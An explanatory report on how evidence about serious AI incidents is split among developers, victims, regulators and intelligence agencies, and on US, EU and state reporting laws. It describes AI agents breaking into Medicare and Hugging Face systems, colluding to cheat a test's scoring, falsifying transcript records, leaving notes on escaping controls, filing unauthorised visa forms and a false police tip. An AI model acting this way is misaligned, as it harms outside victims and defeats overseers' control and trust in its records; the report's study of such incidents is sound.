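# Sharing evidence about serious AI incidents among regulators, intelligence agencies and developers

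## What is a serious AI incident, and who holds the evidence about it?

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes grave harm, comes close to causing it, or escapes the control of the people operating it. Such events became regular news in 2026. Between July and October, four developers (the companies that train AI models) disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents acted without authority during training or testing. The four were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks by itself rather than only answering questions. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at a security vendor, gives the count of 30 and estimates that the true number is above 80.

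After such an event, somebody has to work out what happened, but usually no single body has all the records. The developer has some, and the organisation whose systems the agent accessed has others. If the incident involves national security, an intelligence agency may hold further records that it won't share with either of them.

An Australian case illustrates the split. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the safeguards usual in public models, was researching medical spending. It broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the episode internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. These dates come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) in Information Age,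 the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, which drew on papers tabled in parliament. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. The defence minister said the portal held aggregate statistics and no patient histories, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### What counts as serious

Laws define a serious AI incident differently. Under the European Union's AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers only harm that has already happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reserves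 "AI incident" for actual harm and calls potential harm an "AI hazard" in its explanation of the terms, *Name it to tame it*.

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the largest AI models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

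The Medicare break-in probably does not qualify under that list, even leaving aside whether a Californian law applies in Australia. Nobody was hurt, and the fourth kind would require the agent to have deceived OpenAI itself. Many of the events that alarmed governments in 2026 likewise involved little damage but a clear loss of control, so a definition based on harm alone would exclude most of them.

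### When the AI is the source

Computer security has an older term, *security incident*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data, or that breaches security policy. Services Australia had a security incident in this sense, but OpenAI's problem was different because nobody had attacked the company.

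On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named that second problem an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. According to National Law Review, a control incident is one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or to keep humans in oversight. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system is the target.

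The two can overlap, as they did in the Medicare case, but they don't have to. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats this as a control incident without a conventional intrusion, and notes that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

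The word "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by the operator or by an adversary, for example through prompt injection, where an attacker hides commands in text that the model will read. The TechRadar article objects that this leaves out events that matter just as much to the victim. The exclusion is also hard to apply. An organisation looking at its own server logs can see an agent breaking in, but often cannot tell whether anyone instructed it to. Classifying the event therefore requires the developer's records, and perhaps an intelligence agency's as well.

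Control incidents are only one kind of serious AI incident. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed a wider division between AI as the object of an attack and AI as the subject, and put misuse in the second category. If a model followed a criminal's instructions and helped build a biological weapon, that would be a serious AI incident but not a control incident.

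The October definitions describe a control near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers any harm narrowly avoided. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figures do not show how often ordinary products would fail. The attempt caused no harm, but the agent had already acted, so under the agencies' wording it looks more like an incident than a near-miss. An agent that looked for a way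 out of its test environment and failed to find one would better fit the definition of a near-miss.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that people confuse three separate activities. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them as follows.

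- Information sharing is a continuing exchange, in several directions and usually voluntary, meant to prevent the next problem.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after a defined event, and it generally runs one way, from company to government.
- Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering, in real time.

The Forum would leave most near-misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad reporting duties make serious cases harder to spot and make companies cautious about what they tell each other. That may well be right, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report.

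OpenAI's email to Services Australia doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. It went to the victim, a government agency, through an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Word took nine days to reach the parts of government whose job was to act on it: the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute, Information Age found.

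### Who holds what

The table shows which evidence each party usually holds. A regulator here means a civil authority that enforces safety, consumer or product law, including a US state attorney general. An intelligence agency is a body that collects or analyses secret information for national security.

| Holder | What it typically has | What it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model weights; checkpoints (copies saved during training); transcripts of the model's actions and written reasoning; test-environment logs | A view inside the victim's systems |
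| Victim | Server, account and audit logs; whatever the agent left behind | The reason the agent acted, and whether anyone instructed it |
| Regulator | Complaints, incident reports, documents it has compelled | Events that nobody reported |
| Intelligence agency | Intercepted communications; attribution (a judgment of who was behind an act); records of secret AI deployments | The developer's internal records, unless the developer hands them over |

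The developer holds by far the most evidence. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs to find its first three break-ins, Fortune (2026) reported, and later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An outsider could not have known where to look. Investigators also can't just run the model again, because AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions. Participants raised this difficulty at the NIST workshop, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, and it is one reason the October guidance calls for developers to preserve weights and logs. Outsiders mostly get access at the developer's invitation. For example, Anthropic agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, for an initial eight weeks.

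Victims hold less evidence, but theirs is independent. The TechRadar article recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and checking it against logs on the receiving system, which the agent did not write. In a small case in Philadelphia, Anthropic and the police each held part of the evidence. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. The police knew nothing of it until Anthropic told them in October. According to *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) in the Los Angeles Times, they then found the submission in the site's records and could add that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, which Anthropic had no means of knowing.

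Regulators start with little information about an incident. On California's reporting form, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether they were using the model internally. To learn more, regulators have to ask follow-up questions or make legal demands, and they may not know whom to ask. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reported that Anthropic did not name the affected organisations when it published its October findings, at the request of some of them, though it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

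### How national security comes in

An incident can acquire a national security side by four routes, and more than one may apply.

Raunak and Cihon describe a scenario in which a foreign state uses many accounts with one AI provider to run offensive cyber operations. The provider sees the accounts and the prompts, but an intelligence agency may be the only body that can identify who is using the accounts.

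*A dangerous capability.* The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, that it considered too powerful to release widely and securely. In the incident that most worried the company, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. A complete transcript of such an incident shows how the failure happened, and could also help someone repeat it.

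The victim can be a government system, such as the Medicare portal. The portal's contents were harmless, but a detailed account of how the agent got in describes a weakness in a government network.

*Military or intelligence use.* Officials told Albergotti (2025) that Anthropic's models were in some cases the only top-tier ones cleared for top secret work (*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*). If a model failed during that work, the prompts, outputs and logs could all be on a secret network that the developer can't ordinarily access. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

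### The vocabulary of secrecy

Governments classify information by formally marking it as secret, which makes unauthorised disclosure punishable. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and officials may mark only information that meets a legal test. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but to see a particular document they must also have a need to know, meaning a specific official task that requires it. A compartment further limits access to named people among those with the right clearance. Under originator control, the recipient may not pass information on without the consent of the body that supplied it.

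Suppose an allied country intercepts messages showing that foreign hackers steered an AI agent into a hospital's network, and gives them to the NSA. The hospital's regulator has an investigator with a Top Secret clearance, but she cannot read the messages until someone accepts that her inquiry requires them and adds her to the compartment. When she reads them, she learns that an adversary was directing the agent, so this was not a control incident. She is not allowed to tell the developer this or write it in her report until the ally consents.

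Commercial confidentiality is different from classification, although the two can look the same from outside. A developer that withholds a transcript as a trade secret is relying on private rights, which a court or regulator can often override. Rules for unclassified material can still use the language of classification. California, for example, limits access to reports on developers' internal use of their models to staff with a "specific need to know".

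### What accountability requires

Accountability for a serious AI incident means finding the cause, assigning responsibility, repairing the harm and informing the public. These tasks require different evidence. Evidence of the cause is mostly in transcripts and logs. Assigning responsibility depends more on dates and messages that show who knew and what they did next. Repairing the harm depends on knowing who the victims are. The public needs an account that someone has checked against the underlying records, but does not need model weights or intercepts. When the records are secret, that account is usually an unclassified summary.

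Australia has tried to do all four. It opened a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a more secure platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A task force began examining whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing law was adequate, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. The government also promised to examine why its own systems had not detected the breach. The prime minister made the breach public two weeks after OpenAI's email. More details, including the nine days the news took to pass through the government, came out in late November, when a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request.

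## Who obtained the evidence after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Over the next four months, consultants, two nonprofit research groups, state and federal officials, and independent researchers sought evidence about the incident. Some of them could demand it by law rather than just ask for it, yet most of what the public knows still comes from OpenAI.

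### From the first warnings to the first reports

The first signs came two months before the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report on the case, an agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file on 13 May. By 26 May other agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and tightened the agents' access. Testing resumed on 7 July.

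The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network prompted a new investigation, and on 20 July the two companies concluded that they were probably looking at the same event.

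OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. Until then, Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not whom they had attacked. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents kept their files.

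OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* highlighted the company's admission that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

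### What the victim could get

Hugging Face had its own server records and hired forensic specialists to help investigate. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It tried to analyse the attack with proprietary AI models, but their safety guardrails blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

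None of this could show what the agents had been trying to do. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the details of the hack for the industry to study. He made the request public on 25 July. By 27 July OpenAI had joined a forensic investigation and promised a technical report, but had not publicly agreed to release the agent traces, the step-by-step records of each agent's work. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* noted that credentials and details of exploitable flaws might have to be removed before a public release.

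Hugging Face could not force OpenAI to hand over evidence without suing. Delangue showed little interest in a dispute and said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The investigators OpenAI invited

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, started work in the first days of the response. OpenAI (2026) said that its external advisers, including CrowdStrike, were checking its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks and to third parties. No other outsider had as wide a remit. But OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of several experts retained to assist its lawyers. US companies often hire forensic firms this way so they can argue that legal privilege protects the findings from disclosure in court, though judges sometimes reject the argument. A consultant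 in this position can't force its client to hand anything over and normally needs the client's permission to publish.

METR and Redwood published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which sets out the terms the three investigators reached with OpenAI on 29 July. They would spend two days on OpenAI's premises and answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. OpenAI added the last question. The team took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

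OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so in practice the investigation covered one week. The May warnings and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure fell outside that period. Greenblatt (2026) listed other exclusions: how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise had gone, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were.

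The researchers' visits took six days instead of two. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, and for the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model.

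This was enough for a detailed account. Around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored so that the agents could cheat on it.

Two problems with the evidence will probably recur in other cases. The first was volume. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it described the use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively.

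Agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, deliberately falsifying the record of a command in over 7% of the transcripts, though every example the team found was a small and obvious experiment. Agents also had administrator access to the system holding their messages by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages significantly, but could not rule it out.

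OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the researchers' work. The researchers' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. The first page of the public report includes a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The researchers also acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their editing decisions.

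Critics focused on these terms. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that “providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release,” according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. The commenter asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, has after a crash. Another replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first batch of data proved inadequate. Wijk and colleagues also defended the arrangement, calling OpenAI very forthcoming and the exercise a strong precedent.

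The criticism of the scope seems stronger than the criticism of the findings. The transcripts show fairly well what the agents did, but not which staff understood the warnings in May and June or why testing went ahead. On those points the public has only OpenAI's word. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations with much broader access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI has also become somewhat more open. METR lists a later project in which one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

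### Letters from the states and Congress

Fifteen Republican state attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and information in a letter to Altman dated 3 August (State attorneys general, 2026). The request included notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself about escaping OpenAI's controls, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. The Iowa Attorney General said the coalition also wanted OpenAI to ensure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing.

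A preservation letter puts a company on notice that a lawsuit is likely, so a court can penalise the company for destroying evidence afterwards. The letter doesn't obtain any documents itself. Timing also matters, because sensible steps to remove an intruder can erase evidence unless someone copies it first. By 3 August OpenAI had reinstalled the software on compromised machines and begun rebuilding the affected systems. It reported preserving some of the relevant storage and the files that its agents had left with the outside service.

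Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legal demand that a court can enforce. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced the subpoena on 24 August, two days before the two reports came out. There is no public account of what OpenAI handed over in response.

Members of Congress mostly relied on voluntary requests. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing, but as the minority party they could not issue a subpoena. House members also asked for internal incident logs by 24 August. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI supplied some of the logs a week late.

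Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, had more leverage because Senate subcommittees can issue subpoenas. He started with a letter on 9 September containing 16 questions and a 1 October deadline for answers and documents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked why testing had continued and requested a list of every occasion since OpenAI's founding when its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. Both requests fell outside METR and Redwood's agreement.

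MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details about the main model and had not let the outside researchers query it. He cited the researchers' report when he accused OpenAI of knowingly letting rogue agents continue, but MeriTalk noted that the researchers had not examined when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's own report supports his accusation better, since it describes the decision on 27 June not to stop the test. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communications. A committee could check that explanation against internal messages and publish its findings. Nothing made public so far shows whether OpenAI met Hawley's deadline.

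### The Federal Trade Commission and California

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had taken early steps towards an investigation before OpenAI disclosed the hack. A person with knowledge of the inquiry said in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* that it was based on the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and that the agency wanted documents, as well as testimony from top executives. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency was seeking records on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing and privacy material.

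*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR. If METR kept a copy of the private report it gave OpenAI, a legal demand might give the FTC the passages of reasoning that OpenAI withheld from the public version. Such a demand might also make companies warier of inviting outside researchers in. Federal law restricts what the FTC may release from documents it obtains by compulsion, so the public would probably see them only if the agency brought a case.

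California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of the month. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice described a broader inquiry into security incidents involving OpenAI's models and invited anyone with information to come forward. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

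Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the complaint revealed that the company had told his office it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautioned that these were cases the company had reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, the figure for OpenAI alone matches the threshold in TechRadar's estimate for four developers combined. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave the number in response to the subpoena or volunteered it.

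CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack “only one of 80 known incidents”. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he also argued the true extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because the company had not been transparent. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims. If the case proceeds, California can demand documents and sworn testimony under a judge's supervision, and evidence used in open court becomes public unless the judge seals it.

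### What federal security agencies knew

The FBI seems to have heard about the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after someone had notified the FBI. This fits with what Hugging Face said on 16 July, that it had gone to law enforcement. At that point Hugging Face could report that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was.

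OpenAI's spokesperson said in the week of the disclosure that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. A person familiar with the matter said this contact had begun once OpenAI learned of the breach. Neither named an agency or gave a date. In the section of its technical report on the initial response, OpenAI names its outside advisers and affected companies but no government body. The published accounts therefore do not establish when the NSA or CISA learned that OpenAI's models were responsible, or whether OpenAI told them directly.

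Some federal agencies later heard from OpenAI as victims. On 25 September the company said it had notified dozens of third parties about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models. They included the departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to newspaper reports cited in MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI said it would generally withhold names where necessary to protect those affected, and that they were free to identify themselves. This protects organisations with unrepaired weaknesses, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether OpenAI has told everyone it should.

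### Traces that anyone could find

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany with no subpoena or agreement with OpenAI, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts on Hugging Face and sent oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for ways to break in, but saw no sign of a breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

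OpenAI's August report had described the events of 13 May only as the use of one exposed credential to look for a file. OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged, which suggests that Hugging Face had not known about it. Two outside experts agreed that the behaviour matched that of OpenAI's agents. Other researchers have linked such agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after outsiders reported them.

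Anyone can study or publish public traces without OpenAI's permission. But these traces exist only where an agent leaves something in a public place, and they show little of its reasoning. Wiedermann-Moeller's discovery also exposed a weakness in the August investigation: the researchers with access to the agents' reasoning had agreed to leave May out.

### Incidents at Anthropic and at outside testers

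Hugging Face found its intruder within days, from its own systems. In the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, the recipients had much less chance of noticing anything. Anthropic's model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, and an incomplete application could easily look like the work of a person who had given up halfway. The applications became evidence of a control incident only when someone read them alongside the model's transcripts. The false murder tip was in the Philadelphia police's records for more than two months before anyone there knew its source.

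Here the evidence came out because the developer searched for it and chose to disclose it. METR will have more time to check than it did at OpenAI, since Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks. The FTC's subpoena is a second way to obtain evidence that does not require Anthropic's consent.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was running the tests in which agents took unauthorised actions, so it could count the runs and publish the result itself without waiting for a developer to find the incidents. Wijk and colleagues cite its report when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Irregular, a private security company that tests AI models, also had an incident. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that both organisations' incidents were separate from the Hugging Face attack. They may still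 have had a common cause, but METR and Redwood could not investigate this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents' behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

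## What must a developer report to the authorities, and how soon?

OpenAI chose to tell the public about the Hugging Face break-in, and it may have had no legal duty in the United States to report it to any government body. California already requires AI developers to report some incidents, and New York will from January 2027. The European Union has one set of reporting rules for high-risk AI systems and another for the largest general-purpose models. A 2022 US law covers cyber incidents in general, but its duties have not taken effect yet. How soon a developer must report often depends more on which event starts the reporting period than on the number of days allowed.

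### California and New York

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that train "frontier" models, meaning models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

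An analysis by a California State Assembly committee described the deadline as 15 days from the incident. The enacted law counts the 15 days from discovery, so a developer that finds an incident months late still has 15 days to report it. A developer that doesn't search its logs may never discover an incident, in which case the 15 days never begin.

Few events must be reported under SB 53, because it covers only serious actual harm and dangerous deception of the developer. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation.

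California also requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months by default, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, though a developer can specify another reasonable schedule. They could reveal problems during testing that fall short of a critical safety incident. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that requiring companies to report assessments, without setting minimum standards for carrying them out, gives them a reason to assess less.

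New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident but sets a shorter deadline. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. The second test makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by putting off its formal conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

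Reports in New York will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

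Illinois has adopted the same definition in its SB 315, according to Arnold and Llerena. California and New York may each formally designate an equivalent federal reporting standard that developers can follow instead. New York would still require a copy of each report.

### The European Union

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in medical devices, hiring and critical infrastructure. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and normally no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread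 infringement. A provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those dates, Article 73 will have little practical effect.

Article 55 is more relevant to the incidents of 2026, because it covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Since August 2025 their providers have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The article doesn't specify a number of days, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does for companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

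The code gives developers 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the developer must also send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the related documents for five years. Each report must include the chain of events, the model's role and an analysis of the root cause.

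Signatories must also monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them. Researchers such as Wiedermann-Moeller, who traced OpenAI's agents from public records, could use such a channel. However, the Future of Life Institute's review of company practices, which used documents mostly from 2025 or earlier, found no information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

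Signing the code is voluntary, but providers covered by Article 55 must comply with the article whether or not they sign. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### US cyber incident reporting

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left the details to CISA. The agency sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review on 11 November, and its final provisions and effective date were unknown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. For now, companies outside the federal government can report to CISA voluntarily, using a more detailed form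 that the agency introduced on 9 November.

Once the rule applies, a covered organisation will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The 2024 proposal would cover most organisations larger than a small business in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, and some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) gives an estimate of about 316,000 covered organisations.

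CIRCIA requires the organisation whose systems were affected to report the incident. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital has to report it, and may not know that an AI developer was involved. CISA will be able to subpoena organisations that fail to report, and the government can then go to court. The proposed rule would require organisations to keep records related to a reported incident for two years.

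The table sets out the five regimes as of early December 2026.

| Law and status | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Required content | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | Cal OES; for imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
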